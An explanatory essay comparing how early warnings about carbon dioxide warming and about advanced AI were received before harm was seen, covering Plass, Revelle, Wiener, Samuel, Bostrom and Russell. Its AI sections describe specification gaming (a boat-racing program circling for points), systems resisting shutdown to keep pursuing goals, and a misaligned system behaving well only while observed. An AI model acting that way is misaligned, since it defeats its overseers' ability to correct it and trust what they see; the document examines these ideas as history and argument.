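# How early warnings about carbon dioxide and advanced AI were received before any harm was observed

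## What was warned of, and what had been observed at the time

Burning coal, oil or natural gas releases carbon dioxide. From the 1950s, a small number of scientists argued that the gas was building up in the atmosphere and would eventually warm the planet. From about 1960, an even smaller number of people, at first mathematicians and later philosophers and computer scientists, argued that machines able to learn and plan might escape human control. This concern later developed into the idea of advanced AI risk, the possibility that artificial intelligence (AI) systems at least as capable as people will cause catastrophe by pursuing aims their makers did not intend.

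People who gave early warnings about carbon dioxide and advanced AI were describing damage that nobody had yet seen, as their critics often and correctly pointed out. But some of the steps leading to that damage could already be observed when most of these warnings appeared. The number of observable steps differed between the two cases and changed from one decade to the next.

### The greenhouse effect and climate sensitivity

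Sunlight passes through clear air with little loss and warms the ground. The ground gives the energy back as infrared radiation, which air does not let through so easily. The physicist Gilbert Plass explained in *Carbon Dioxide and the Climate* (American Scientist, 1956) that oxygen, nitrogen and argon absorb almost none of this radiation, while three scarce gases (water vapour, carbon dioxide and ozone) absorb a good deal. These gases radiate part of the energy back down, which makes the surface warmer than it would be under a fully transparent sky. This is called the greenhouse effect, although a real greenhouse keeps warm mainly because the glass stops warm air from rising away.

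It is less obvious why adding *more* carbon dioxide should matter, and for half a century most experts thought it would not. Around 1900 an assistant to the Swedish physicist Knut Ångström sent infrared through a tube of the gas and found that cutting the quantity of gas by a third made almost no difference to how much infrared got through. Carbon dioxide seemed to be absorbing all it could already. The historian Spencer Weart explains the experiment's flaws in the American Institute of Physics' *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2024). The assistant's measurements were less precise than he thought, but the larger mistake was to treat the atmosphere as a single tube of gas. The atmosphere is a stack of layers, and heat leaves the planet from the thin ones near the top. Extra carbon dioxide raises the level from which radiation escapes. The air at that height is colder and radiates less,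 so the planet receives more energy than it loses until the lower layers and the ground warm enough to restore the balance. Water vapour absorbs in some of the same parts of the spectrum, but it does not prevent this effect because the high layers hold very little of it.

Climate sensitivity is the eventual rise in average global temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles. Scientists quote the figure per doubling because each doubling adds roughly the same warming, whatever the starting point. If S is the climate sensitivity, C₀ the old concentration and C the new one, the eventual warming is about

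S × log₂(C / C₀).

If S is 3 °C, a 25 per cent increase in carbon dioxide eventually causes just under 1 °C of warming, and a quadrupling causes 6 °C. Temperatures take decades to centuries to settle because the oceans keep absorbing heat.

S is the amount of outgoing energy that a doubling of carbon dioxide holds back, multiplied by how much the surface warms for each unit held back. Plass put S at 3.6 °C. The climate scientist Gavin Schmidt redid the calculation for American Scientist in 2010 and found that Plass had in effect multiplied 8.3 watts per square metre by 0.43 °C per watt. Schmidt's modern values were about 4 and 0.3, which give only 1.2 °C. Neither result includes feedbacks. The best understood feedback is that warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat. With feedbacks included, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that reviews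 the research, put the likely range in 2021 at 2.5 to 4 °C. Plass's estimate falls inside that range, and Schmidt is surely right that this was partly luck.

### The carbon dioxide warnings, 1953 to 1977

The idea that industry might warm the world is older than the warnings about it. In 1896 the Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the world by 5 or 6 °C, but he thought the doubling might take three thousand years and did not mind the prospect. Scientists began to regard warming as a potential danger only in the late 1950s, according to Weart's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (Physics Today, 1997).

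Plass was slightly ahead of them. In May 1953, according to a history in The Conversation (2023), he told a meeting of the American Geophysical Union that industry was discharging enough carbon dioxide to raise the average temperature by 1.5 degrees a century. His 1956 article put the warming at 1.1 °C a century. Temperatures had risen at about that rate since 1900, though he allowed that the match might be a coincidence. He thought people would burn all the known coal and oil within about a thousand years, causing at least 7 °C of warming. He also said that if temperature and carbon dioxide had both continued to rise by the end of the century, that would firmly establish the gas as a cause of climatic change.

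A common reply was that the sea would absorb the extra gas. In *Carbon dioxide exchange between atmosphere and ocean* (1957), Roger Revelle and Hans Suess of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California explained why this was doubtful. Surface water takes up carbon dioxide within a decade or so, but the gas makes the water more acidic, which drives most of it out again. The surface layer could therefore hold barely a tenth of what a simple calculation suggested. Revelle and Suess called the increase small at present but wrote that it "may become significant" in future decades if fuel use kept growing exponentially. Revelle's own projection assumed steady emissions, so the increase levelled off at no more than 40 per cent.

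The warnings became sharper in March 1963, when the Conservation Foundation, an American philanthropic body, brought six experts together in New York. They included Plass and Charles David Keeling, whose measurements on a Hawaiian volcano had begun to show the carbon dioxide concentration rising. Rebecca John quotes their report at length in DeSmog's *1963 Conference Put Carbon Dioxide and Climate Change in the Spotlight* (2024). The participants projected that burning all known fossil fuel reserves within 500 years would quadruple atmospheric carbon dioxide and warm the surface by 7 °C. (Plass's estimate of 3.6 °C per doubling gives 7.2 °C for two doublings, so the figure looks like his.) They wrote that half that warming would "almost surely" melt the polar ice caps and flood New York and London. They did not think the threat was immediate, and wrote of its significance for "the generations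 to follow".

In 1965 the White House published a similar warning in *Restoring the Quality of Our Environment*, a report by the President's Science Advisory Committee. Revelle chaired the group of five, including Keeling and the geochemist Wallace Broecker, that wrote its appendix on carbon dioxide. They expected about 25 per cent more of the gas by 2000 than in the nineteenth century. According to the most recent published calculation, such an increase would cause between 0.6 and 4 °C of warming. The low figure assumed that the amount of water vapour in the air stayed fixed, and the high one that it rose with temperature. This range corresponds to a climate sensitivity of roughly 2 to 12 °C, and the group thought the calculation was probably too high. They declined to predict the size or nature of the climatic effects and said only that changes "could be deleterious from the point of view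 of human beings". They were much less worried about melting ice than the Conservation Foundation's experts, because they calculated that Antarctica would take 400 years to melt even if half of all the extra energy went into melting it.

By the 1970s the world had been cooling slightly for three decades. Broecker argued in *Climatic change* (1975) that a natural cooling had more than cancelled the warming from carbon dioxide since 1940, that it would soon end, and that early in the next century temperatures would exceed any in the last thousand years. He made the forecast conditional on man-made dust being unimportant. He inferred the natural changes from cycles of 80 and 180 years that other researchers had found in a Greenland ice core. Weart, in *Wally Broecker's Intuition*, judges that Broecker's prediction was right but his argument for it was wrong.

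The National Academy of Sciences followed in 1977 with a study of energy and climate. Its *Overview and Recommendations* put the rise in carbon dioxide since the industrial revolution at about 13 per cent. The best available model predicted that each doubling of carbon dioxide would bring 2 to 3 °C of warming at middle latitudes and three or four times as much near the poles. Concentrations might reach four to eight times the pre-industrial level between 2150 and 2200, warming the globe by more than 6 °C. In the same chapter, the panel conceded that energy use had grown manyfold and that "large-scale effects on climate are not readily apparent".

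### The warnings about advanced AI, 1960 to 2019

In the 1860s, the novelist Samuel Butler imagined machines taking over from mankind. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, thought there was more concrete evidence by 1960. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) described programs that played checkers. Such a program scored each possible move by weighing factors like pieces gained and mobility. It periodically reviewed its past games and adjusted the weights to fit the wins better than the losses. After 10 to 20 hours, it could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener took this to mean that the makers no longer had fully effective control. Arthur Samuel, who had written IBM's checkers program, flatly rejected this interpretation.

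Wiener worried about machines that work fast and follow instructions literally, not about malicious ones. People might understand how a machine was doing its task only long after it had finished. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity might bankrupt its owner by making far more bottles than he could sell. A military machine would have to learn from war games, since enough real nuclear wars to learn from would leave nobody alive. If the rules of the game did not match what the country wanted, the machine might secure "a nominal victory on points" by sacrificing national survival.

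In 1965, according to History of Information's *Irving John Good Originates the Concept of the Technological Singularity*, the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better one, and Good expected an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. He hardly meant this as a warning. organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's* includes his statement that human survival depended on building such a machine early. His warning was a proviso that the machine must be docile enough to tell people how to keep it under control.

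The next widely read statement came 35 years later, in April 2000, when Bill Joy, co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems, published "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us" in *Wired*. Joy grouped intelligent robots with genetic engineering and nanotechnology because each might produce things that copy themselves, and he wanted researchers to give up some lines of work altogether. A good part of the essay concerned deliberate misuse, so it fits less well with the other warnings described here. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, made the argument about control at book length in *Superintelligence* (2014). Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, began to warn in public the same year. In *Human Compatible* (2019), he argued that the usual way of building AI, in which people fix an objective and the machine optimises it, was itself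 the mistake.

Keeling, Revelle and Broecker served on the same panel, Keeling and Plass had attended another meeting together two years earlier, and all four were trying to estimate the same few quantities, such as climate sensitivity. The writers who warned about AI had no equivalent quantity to estimate. They shared an argument, but each worked in a different discipline and started more or less afresh.

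### The core argument about AI, step by step

**Capable systems are possible.** Human brains work by physical means, and no known principle prevents other physical systems from having the same abilities. Good's intelligence explosion adds a claim about how fast machines might gain them. The rest of the argument doesn't depend on that claim, though slower progress would give people more time to notice mistakes.

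**Objectives are hard to specify.** People state part of what they want and leave the rest to common sense. Wiener illustrated this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a father wishes for £200 and receives it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Russell gave a mathematical version in 2014. If a system can adjust many variables but its objective includes only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values in searching for the best score. If people care about one of those omitted variables, a better optimiser makes the outcome worse. A contributor to LessWrong, an online forum that hosted much of the later discussion, remarked in *Norbert Wiener's paper Some Moral and Technical Consequences* on how strongly Wiener's passages overlapped with the forum's own themes.

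**Many objectives reward keeping control.** If a system has a 90 per cent chance of reaching its goal when it keeps running and a 10 per cent chance when someone switches it off, a plan that makes the switch harder to reach scores better. This holds for almost any goal, and the same reasoning applies to gaining money, computing power and freedom from interference. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro made the point in 2008, and Bostrom named it instrumental convergence. The system needs no wish to survive, but it must be able to represent the switch and act on it, which no checkers program could do.

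If all three steps hold, resisting correction would help a capable system achieve a slightly wrong objective, and people may find this out late. Wiener had already warned of such a delay, writing that with a machine that runs faster than its operators can follow, "we may not know, until too late, when to turn it off".

Most informed disagreement has been about the third step. Engineers routinely correct faulty machines, so a critic can accept that objectives are hard to write and still expect designers to catch the errors as they go. Russell himself thought a machine that remained uncertain about what people wanted would have a reason to accept being switched off. Bostrom replied to the optimists that a sufficiently capable system with the wrong aim would behave well as long as it was being observed. His reply is coherent but hard to test, because it implies that good behaviour in tests is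 weak evidence of safety. Before 2022, people had seen small instances of the second step, but the third rested almost entirely on reasoning.

### Who heard the warnings first

The Associated Press and other wire services carried Plass's 1953 talk as far as Sydney, and *Newsweek* and *Time* both covered it that month. Three years later he wrote that a rise of perhaps 4 °C would bring a tropical climate to most of the Earth's surface. The *New York Times* turned this into polar jungles with roaming tigers and "gaudy parrots squawking in the trees", according to Physics Today's *Climate Science, 50 Years Later* (2015). Still, Weart describes the attentive public as a minority of educated people in the American Institute of Physics' *The Public and Climate Change* (2026). He dates wider concern to the early 1970s, when a series of droughts made climate seem like a present problem.

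The Conservation Foundation posted 700 copies of its report, and by May 1964 one had reached the air pollution division of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare. Staff there copied whole passages into a draft of their own, including those on 7 °C of warming and melting ice caps. President Lyndon Johnson mentioned the "steady increase in carbon dioxide" in a message to Congress in February 1965, nine months before he released his advisers' report. Broecker published his 1975 paper in *Science*, for a scientific readership, while the Academy's panel addressed governments and international agencies.

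Wiener at first addressed much the same sort of people. He spoke to a committee of the American Association for the Advancement of Science in Chicago in December 1959, and *Science* printed the text the following May. Newspapers took notice, according to Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist*, a piece unsympathetic to such warnings. In 1949 an editor at the *New York Times* had asked him for an essay on the coming machine age, but turned down two drafts and never ran it. Good wrote for a specialist annual, *Advances in Computers*. No panel like Revelle's followed either man's warnings. Washington appointed a commission on automation in the mid-1960s, but its subject was jobs.

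Joy wrote for people in the technology business. General readers and some wealthy entrepreneurs read Bostrom's book. Russell could address AI researchers as a colleague, and he also wrote a 2014 article for a newspaper, the *Independent*, with the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek. The carbon dioxide warning had reached government within about a dozen years of Plass's talk, while the AI warning was still reaching people mainly through magazines and books half a century after Wiener's.

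### What counts as observed harm

Observed harm is damage of the kind a warning describes that has been seen and traced to the cause given in the warning. Three other kinds of observation are easy to confuse with it. A measured cause is a record showing that the thing blamed is growing. A precursor is an observed change that the warning's mechanism predicts but that does no serious damage itself. The third is a different kind of harm from the same source, which may be deadly without being evidence about the mechanism in the warning.

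| | Carbon dioxide, to 1977 | Advanced AI, to 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured cause | Rising concentration, on record from 1958 | Programs improving at particular tasks, with no common unit |
| Precursor | The warming to about 1940, a doubtful candidate | A game-playing program that exploits its score |
| Harm of another kind | London's killer smog | Biased algorithms; the 2018 self-driving car death |
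| The harm warned of | Not observed | Not observed |

The warming up to about 1940 is the hardest case to classify. Average temperatures around the world rose by about 0.5 °C between 1885 and 1940. Guy Stewart Callendar, an English engineer who studied climate in his spare time, announced in 1938 that carbon dioxide was responsible, and Plass was inclined to agree. It was certainly the kind of change the mechanism predicts. The warming did little damage, and the President's Science Advisory Committee noted that cod had become more plentiful off Greenland. But the committee also estimated that fossil fuels had added only 4 per cent to atmospheric carbon dioxide by 1940, which it thought was probably too little to explain the warming. The formula for climate sensitivity gives a result consistent with that view, since with S at 3 °C, a 4 per cent increase would eventually cause less than 0.2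 °C of warming. Later research, as Weart reports for the American Institute of Physics, traced most of the early warming to natural variation. At best, then, a small part of the warming was a precursor, and nobody at the time could have identified that part.

The table has no row for the cooling that followed. Between 1940 and 1960 the world cooled by about 0.1 °C, although those twenty years accounted for more than 40 per cent of all the fossil carbon dioxide added by 1960. The cooling did not seriously damage the theory, because the expected effect was little more than 0.1 °C of eventual warming, which natural fluctuations could easily hide. It did show that detection, meaning proof that a measured change is larger than natural variation would produce, was not yet possible. Some scientists suspected that smoke and sulphate particles were reflecting sunlight, in which case part of the cooling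 came from the same chimneys as the carbon dioxide. Thomas Peterson and two colleagues (2008) documented that scientists of the 1970s did not agree that an ice age was coming, contrary to an often repeated story.

In December 1952, cold, still air trapped coal smoke over London for five days. The smog killed at least 4,000 people, and some later estimates are as high as 12,000. Burning coal also emits carbon dioxide, but soot and sulphur dioxide caused the deaths. One way to sort such cases is to ask whether fixing the observed harm would also prevent the harm in the warning. Londoners could prevent smog by switching to smokeless fuels, as they did, but those fuels still emitted carbon dioxide.

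In 2016, OpenAI trained a program to play *CoastRunners*, a boat-racing video game, and rewarded it for points. The program found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely, hitting the same targets as they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, rammed other boats and never finished the race, but it outscored human players by about a fifth. Researchers call this specification gaming, which means that an AI system meets its objective as literally stated but in a way its designers did not want. It is a small-scale version of Wiener's bottle factory. It counts as a precursor because it hurt nobody, but only for the second step of the argument, since the program did nothing to stop anyone from switching it off.

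Biased algorithms did hurt people. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would offend again. Among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The program's makers disputed the analysis. Even if it is right, it describes an unfair system under full human control, which any court could have stopped using, so this was a different kind of harm from the one warned of. But a program that learns from arrests because nobody has a record of crimes also has a badly specified objective, so someone who emphasises that step could reasonably see the two kinds of harm as related.

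The death in 2018 looks most like the harm that was warned of. A self-driving Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's software had detected her more than five seconds earlier but kept changing its classification of her and never recognised her as a pedestrian. The safety driver was looking at a phone. She died because of failures in perception and supervision. The car was not pursuing an aim at odds with its makers', and it would have stopped if the driver had braked.

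No harm had been observed from carbon dioxide by 1965 or from advanced AI by 2015, but in both cases there were already relevant observations. In 1956 it was still almost fair to say that there were none for carbon dioxide. Plass admitted then that old measurements could not establish whether carbon dioxide had increased, and he inferred the rise from fuel statistics. Nine years later, Revelle's group could cite some fifteen thousand readings from Hawaii and the South Pole and a rise of 1.36 per cent in five years. Advanced AI risk had no such turning point before 2022. Wiener could report a program that beat its programmer at checkers and others that played fair amateur chess, and later machines went much further, but there was no common scale for these abilities, so nobody could say by what percentage they had increased since 1960.

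## The charge that the warnings were speculative

A warning is speculative if it goes further than its evidence allows. In the early 1960s two Seattle researchers, David Johnson and Arthur Kobler, warned in *Science* that people would leave moral and military decisions to computers, some of which might act too fast for anyone to intervene. In the *Fortune* article *Will the computer outwit man?*, Gilbert Burck (1964) objected that such warnings came "not from experience, but from supposition and extrapolation". He was right about that, but he still thought that only fools would ignore the warnings.

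Critics who called the warnings speculative meant at least four different things. Some meant that nobody had directly measured what the warnings described. Some meant that the conclusion depended on a long series of inferences, all of which had to be correct. Others meant that no test would settle the matter soon. And some meant only that the effects were too remote to matter, which a critic can believe while accepting every step of the reasoning.

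| Complaint | Carbon dioxide, 1938 | Carbon dioxide, 1977 | Advanced AI, 1960 to 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No direct data | Fair: old gas measurements were unreliable | Fair for the warming, not for the gas | Fair for loss of control, less so for badly stated objectives |
| Long chain of inference | Fair | Fair, but with several links measured | Fair |
| No test soon | Fair | A wait of about twenty years | Fair, with no date in sight |
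| Too remote to matter | Widely believed, on a poor assumption | Arguable: the worst effects lay a century or two off | Nobody could date the effects |

The two warnings differ most in the third row. In 1956 Plass said how temperature and carbon dioxide should change by 2000 if he was right, and by the late 1970s most climate scientists expected the warming to become evident around then. Nobody who warned about AI offered a similar prediction. Wiener passed on his friends' forecast that machines would play master-level chess within 10 to 25 years, but he declined to make his own. Even a strong chess program would not have shown that machines were escaping control.

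The most rigorous-sounding complaint is that the warnings depend on long chains of inference. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes Michael Shermer, founder of the Skeptics Society, who said that all such doomsday scenarios need "a long sequence of if-then contingencies", and that the failure of any one would cancel the disaster. If an argument has five steps, and each has an 80 per cent chance of being right given the ones before it, the conclusion has a 33 per cent chance. With ten such steps, the chance falls to 11 per cent.

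I. J. Good's early account of the intelligence explosion, published in an anthology called *The Scientist Speculates* (Good 1962), was a chain of this kind. Someone would build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, they could probably build one equal to a human baby, and for slightly more, one equal to a baby Newton. They would educate this machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and more economical one. Good wrote that an explosive development in science would "unquestionably" follow. That certainty is hard to defend, because he had called an earlier step only probable.

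The carbon dioxide warning also depended on a chain of five links: people had to burn enough fuel, the gas had to stay in the air, extra gas had to trap extra heat, nothing else in the climate could cancel the warming, and the warming had to do damage. Critics attacked all five. If each link had an 80 per cent chance of holding, the whole chain had a 33 per cent chance. But once Keeling's measurements had made the second link nearly certain and better physics had done the same for the third, 80 per cent for each of the other three gave 51 per cent. The length of a chain is therefore a good reason to test its links. Testing them was harder for AI, because most of the links concerned machines that nobody could yet build.

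Yampolskiy replies that there are many routes to a dangerous system, so an objection to one does not rule out the others. This is partly fair, but the route he considers impossible to rebut is someone building a harmful machine on purpose. That is a different warning from one about machines with aims their makers did not intend. He also concedes that the evidence is weaker for future systems, since nobody can test a machine that does not exist.

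### The balance of nature

For most of the first half of the twentieth century, climate experts were confident that the carbon dioxide argument was wrong, not just unproven. Weart (2018), in *The Public and Climate*, traces their confidence to the "balance of nature", the belief that natural processes keep the planet as a whole steady and that people are too puny to upset them.

The belief had religious roots, but scientists also had their own reasons for holding it. Geologists had spent much of the nineteenth century arguing against people who explained the landscape by Noah's Flood, and had come to associate sudden global change with bad science. An earlier alarm, that felling forests changed the local climate, had also gone unconfirmed. Official commissions in several European countries had looked into it, and experts gave them contradictory answers. When national weather agencies had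 enough records to check, they found rises and dips but no steady trend. By 1900 the evidence was against human influence on climate, at least of the kind people had been looking for.

Callendar met this confidence when he made his 1938 claim about carbon dioxide. He later recalled that nearly every expert had rejected his case. In a private note of November 1960, he wrote that the idea of human actions influencing so vast a system was "very repugnant to some". His account would be weak evidence by itself, because he was recalling the rejection of his own work two decades later. The objections his critics found sufficient are better evidence, and the American Institute of Physics history describes them in detail.

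Critics argued that the gas would not stay in the air. The sea holds about fifty times as much carbon as the atmosphere, so they were sure it would absorb any surplus, and they expected plants to grow faster and absorb some too. In 1948 one respected expert wrote that the "self-regulating mechanisms of the carbon cycle" could cope with the carbon from fossil fuels. But the sea's size doesn't show how fast it absorbs carbon. Callendar answered that only a thin surface layer touches the air and that the rest of the ocean would take thousands of years to turn over. Nobody knew the real rate, so neither side could prove its case, yet most scientists treated the sea as a refutation of the warning.

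Critics also argued that extra carbon dioxide would make no difference. Early instruments blurred the absorption bands of carbon dioxide and water vapour, so the two seemed to overlap completely, and water vapour was already blocking that radiation. An official US Weather Bureau publication called this a "fatal blow" to the theory, and the American Meteorological Society's *Compendium of Meteorology* repeated the point in 1951. By then the objection had been open to serious doubt for half a century, because Arrhenius had given much of the modern answer soon after 1900. In 1931 E. O. Hulburt of the US Naval Research Laboratory calculated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the Earth by about 4 °C, but he published in the *Physical Review*, which few meteorologists read.

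Other objections were much stronger. Callendar had calculated only how radiation moves heat and had left out the heat carried by rising air. A warmer atmosphere would hold more moisture and might form more clouds, which reflect sunlight. He admitted that no one could calculate the result. His figures for past carbon dioxide came from measurements that varied with the wind. Nineteenth-century observers had found that the level rose near a flock of sheep and fell in London on a bank holiday. Even so, expectations seem to have affected how people read the figures. As late as 1956, apparently, nobody had remarked on the obvious upward trend in a published graph of measurements since 1800.

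In his history for the American Institute of Physics, Weart concludes that those who brushed Callendar aside were "reasoning well enough", because the warming up to 1940 was mostly natural and the physics was too poorly known to settle the matter. That is a fair defence of scientists who said Callendar had not proved his case, but it doesn't cover the Weather Bureau's statement that "no probable increase" in carbon dioxide could materially affect the balance of radiation. This was also a prediction, and it went at least as far beyond the data as Callendar's did. It escaped the charge of speculation because it agreed with what most scientists already believed, and Weart notes that few people probed arguments that gave the answer they expected.

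### Samuel's answer to Wiener

Wiener began his 1960 paper by attacking a similar assumption about machines. People said that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, and often took this to mean that its makers could step in at any time and change what it was doing. Wiener complained that, because of this belief, many had "pooh-poohed the dangers of machine techniques".

Arthur Samuel defended the saying in *Science* that September. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*). He argued that it has no will and, except for rare malfunctions, puts out only what someone has put in. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or are derived from them by rules the programmer set.

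Samuel knew the evidence better than anybody, because he had written IBM's checkers program. Burck explains that the program could not examine every line of play, because a game offers about 10⁴⁰ choices. Samuel gave it one routine for remembering past positions and how they had turned out, and another for improving the way it judged new ones. Before long it beat him consistently. Samuel said it won because its memory, accuracy and speed let it finish in seconds an unimaginative analysis that would take a person years, and he did not take its wins as a sign of superiority.

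So the two men agreed on what the program did. They disagreed about what followed, and the saying that Samuel defended can mean three different things:

- **Cause.** Everything a machine does results from its program and the data it receives.
- **Foresight.** The programmer can know in advance what the machine will do.
- **Control.** The machine will pursue what the programmer wanted.

The statement about cause is true of every computer, including computers that learn. But it does not imply the other two statements, and only those would have answered Wiener.

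The programmer of a machine that learns can cause its behavior without being able to foresee it. The programmer writes a rule for adjusting the weights, and the games that the machine plays determine their values. Samuel wrote the rule for his program, but he could not have written down the final weights beforehand. If he could, the program would not have needed to learn. In 2017 the company DeepMind described AlphaGo Zero, a program that started with only the rules of the board game Go and trained by playing against itself. It then won all 100 games it played against the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol a year earlier. None of its programmers could have taught it to play like that. Samuel had argued that instructing a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of intelligence, "or at least of understanding", than the machine is to simulate. DeepMind's engineers understood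 learning, but they did not need to understand what the program would learn.

Control can fail without any learning. In the tale of the sorcerer's apprentice, which Wiener used, the broom carries water exactly as the boy tells it to, and he nearly drowns because he never told it when to stop. Wiener worried that "the purpose put into the machine" might only imitate what people really desired, and the saying that only what goes in comes out, read literally, is a decent summary of that worry. The boat-racing program in *CoastRunners* also did what its reward specified.

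Samuel's reply did have a basis in Wiener's writing. Wiener had compared clever machines to clever slaves and written that complete subservience and complete intelligence "do not go together", which made it sound as if a machine might come to resent its orders. A newspaper clipping that Freethink reproduces has the headline "Machines That Think Held Evil". Samuel's reply works well enough against the fear of a rebellious machine, but it doesn't address the bottle factory, where the machine obeys perfectly and ruins its owner.

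Samuel closed with an argument about free will that had little to do with checkers. To disagree with him, he wrote, one must believe either in magic or that the human will is an illusion and people act as mechanically as machines. He assumed that his readers would reject both. But colleagues such as Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the founders of AI research, readily accepted the second, holding that a person is no more or less determinate than a computer. They were also among the field's greatest enthusiasts, so a view about free will did not settle whether machines were dangerous. Samuel nevertheless relied on his own view of free will to decide whether the danger was worth considering.

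He allowed one exception, which was that somebody might build a machine as complex as a brain and it might act independently. In Burck's article he put the chance at about that of every American having a heart attack on the same night. Burck added an estimate, from unnamed "others", that copying the brain would cost more than a quintillion dollars, at 5 cents for each cell and 1 cent for each connection. That total is about a million times too high. The article gives the brain 10 billion cells with about 100 connections each and sometimes as many as 10,000. Even if every cell had 10,000, the connections would cost one trillion dollars and the cells half a billion. A trillion dollars still exceeded the annual output of the United States, so the machine would have been unaffordable anyway. But as with the argument from sea water, an impressive number seems to have been accepted because it supported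 a conclusion that few people doubted.

Samuel did not change his mind. In *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) wrote that AI was "neither a myth nor a threat to man". Nearly twenty years later, in draft comments on an older paper by Wiener, Samuel (1981) called Wiener's fears "largely unjustified" and an "almost paranoid obsession". But much of the same draft supports Wiener. Samuel explained that Wiener had been calm in 1952 because he thought computers would always be bulky and limited compared with the brain, and that microchips had since removed much of this difference. He even feared that Wiener would have been more obsessed had he foreseen them. He also agreed with Wiener's earlier statement that the danger in machines was that of "a material embodiment of our own stupidities and shortcomings", which comes close to describing the bottle factory. By 1981 much of the quarrel was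 about blame, and Samuel complained that people were "flaying the computer for man's failings".

Assumptions of this kind have lasted. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) examine the dispute over whether human-level AI would transform society, not whether it would be dangerous. They find that the two sides disagree less over the technology than over three broader questions: whether intelligence can exist outside biology, how far ahead a forecast should look, and what path technical progress takes over the long run. Samuel's confidence mainly concerned the first, but by the 2010s most of the argument had moved to the other two.

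### Too far off to matter

In the 1930s and 1940s older people said that winters had been harder in their youth, and weather records showed they were right. Magazines reported the warming without much alarm. *Time* reported in 1939 that meteorologists did not know whether the warm trend would last "20 years or 20,000 years". A 1950 article predicted that farmers would cultivate "vast new food-producing areas". Writers who mentioned carbon dioxide usually listed it beside volcanoes and changes in the sun, and according to Weart, readers took it for one of many barely plausible stories about the distant future. A few reports were darker, predicting new deserts or drowned coastal cities, and *Life* raised the concern that a hotter climate would make everyone lazy.

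Several of the scientists who developed the theory looked forward to the warming. Arrhenius wrote in 1908 of "more equable and better climates" and larger harvests. His friend Nils Ekholm thought people might one day regulate the climate as they pleased. Callendar expected crops to improve and the return of the glaciers to be delayed indefinitely. His critics in 1938 were therefore rejecting a claim about cause and effect that he had not presented as a danger.

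People placed the warming so far away largely because they assumed that fuel use would stay level or grow slowly. A well-known estimate of 1924 held that burning fuel would take 500 years to double the carbon dioxide in the air, even if the sea absorbed none of it. On the assumption of steady burning, each year adds 1/500 of the original amount. But population tripled over the twentieth century and the use of fossil energy per person quadrupled, so emissions grew about twelvefold, or roughly 2.5 per cent a year. At that rate the share added after t years is

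(e^(0.025t) − 1) / (500 × 0.025),

which reaches 1, a doubling, after about 104 years. The sea has in fact taken up a good part of the gas, so the real doubling is slower. Still, four of the five centuries disappear without any change to the climate science. Even Plass, with his thousand years of coal and oil, had assumed something close to steady growth by equal steps.

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, gave the best-known version of the argument that the dangers of AI were too remote to work on. He told an interviewer in early 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason that he did not work on overpopulation on Mars (Splinter, *The case against killer robots*). Overpopulation there might be a serious problem in hundreds of years, once people had settled the planet, but working on it now would not be productive. He repeated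 the comparison in March 2016, the day after Google's Go program won its first game against Lee Sedol (Higginbotham, 2016, *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job*). He said he had no objection to other people forming committees on the subject, but he did not want to sit on one.

Ng made two claims and gave more support for the first, that there was no "realistic path" from current software to the feared kind. Translation programs had been trained on more English and Chinese text than any human could read in a lifetime, yet they still translated far worse than people, so he concluded that human-level AI would need significantly different methods. This was a sensible inference from the systems he knew, but it soon looked weaker. In 2018 Microsoft researchers reported a program that matched professional translators on a standard set of Chinese news sentences. Their result shows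 that the weaknesses of 2015 systems gave little support to a forecast measured in centuries, though it doesn't show that Ng was wrong about danger.

His other claim was that there was nothing useful to do yet, and the comparison with Mars fits this claim less well. No one was populating Mars in 2015, but several companies were trying to build AI with general abilities. Demis Hassabis, a founder of one such company, DeepMind, had made an ethics board a condition of selling it to Google. Russell answered in *Human Compatible* that a closer parallel would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. Yampolskiy makes the related point that if safety methods might take longer to develop than the machines themselves, we shouldn't put off starting just because the machines are far off.

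Two expert reports took up the subject in the autumn of 2016. In September, Stanford's One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence (AI100) published its first report, *Artificial Intelligence and Life in 2030* (Stone, Brooks and colleagues, 2016), written by a panel of seventeen people. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind". It wrote that nobody had built machines with "self-sustaining long-term goals and intent" or was likely to in the near future. Most of the people giving warnings would have agreed that the threat was not imminent, just as the Conservation Foundation's experts had agreed in 1963 that melting ice was not an imminent threat. A machine with self-sustaining goals and intent is also closer to the machine with a will of its own, which Samuel denied was possible, than to the one Wiener described, which carries out its instructions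 literally.

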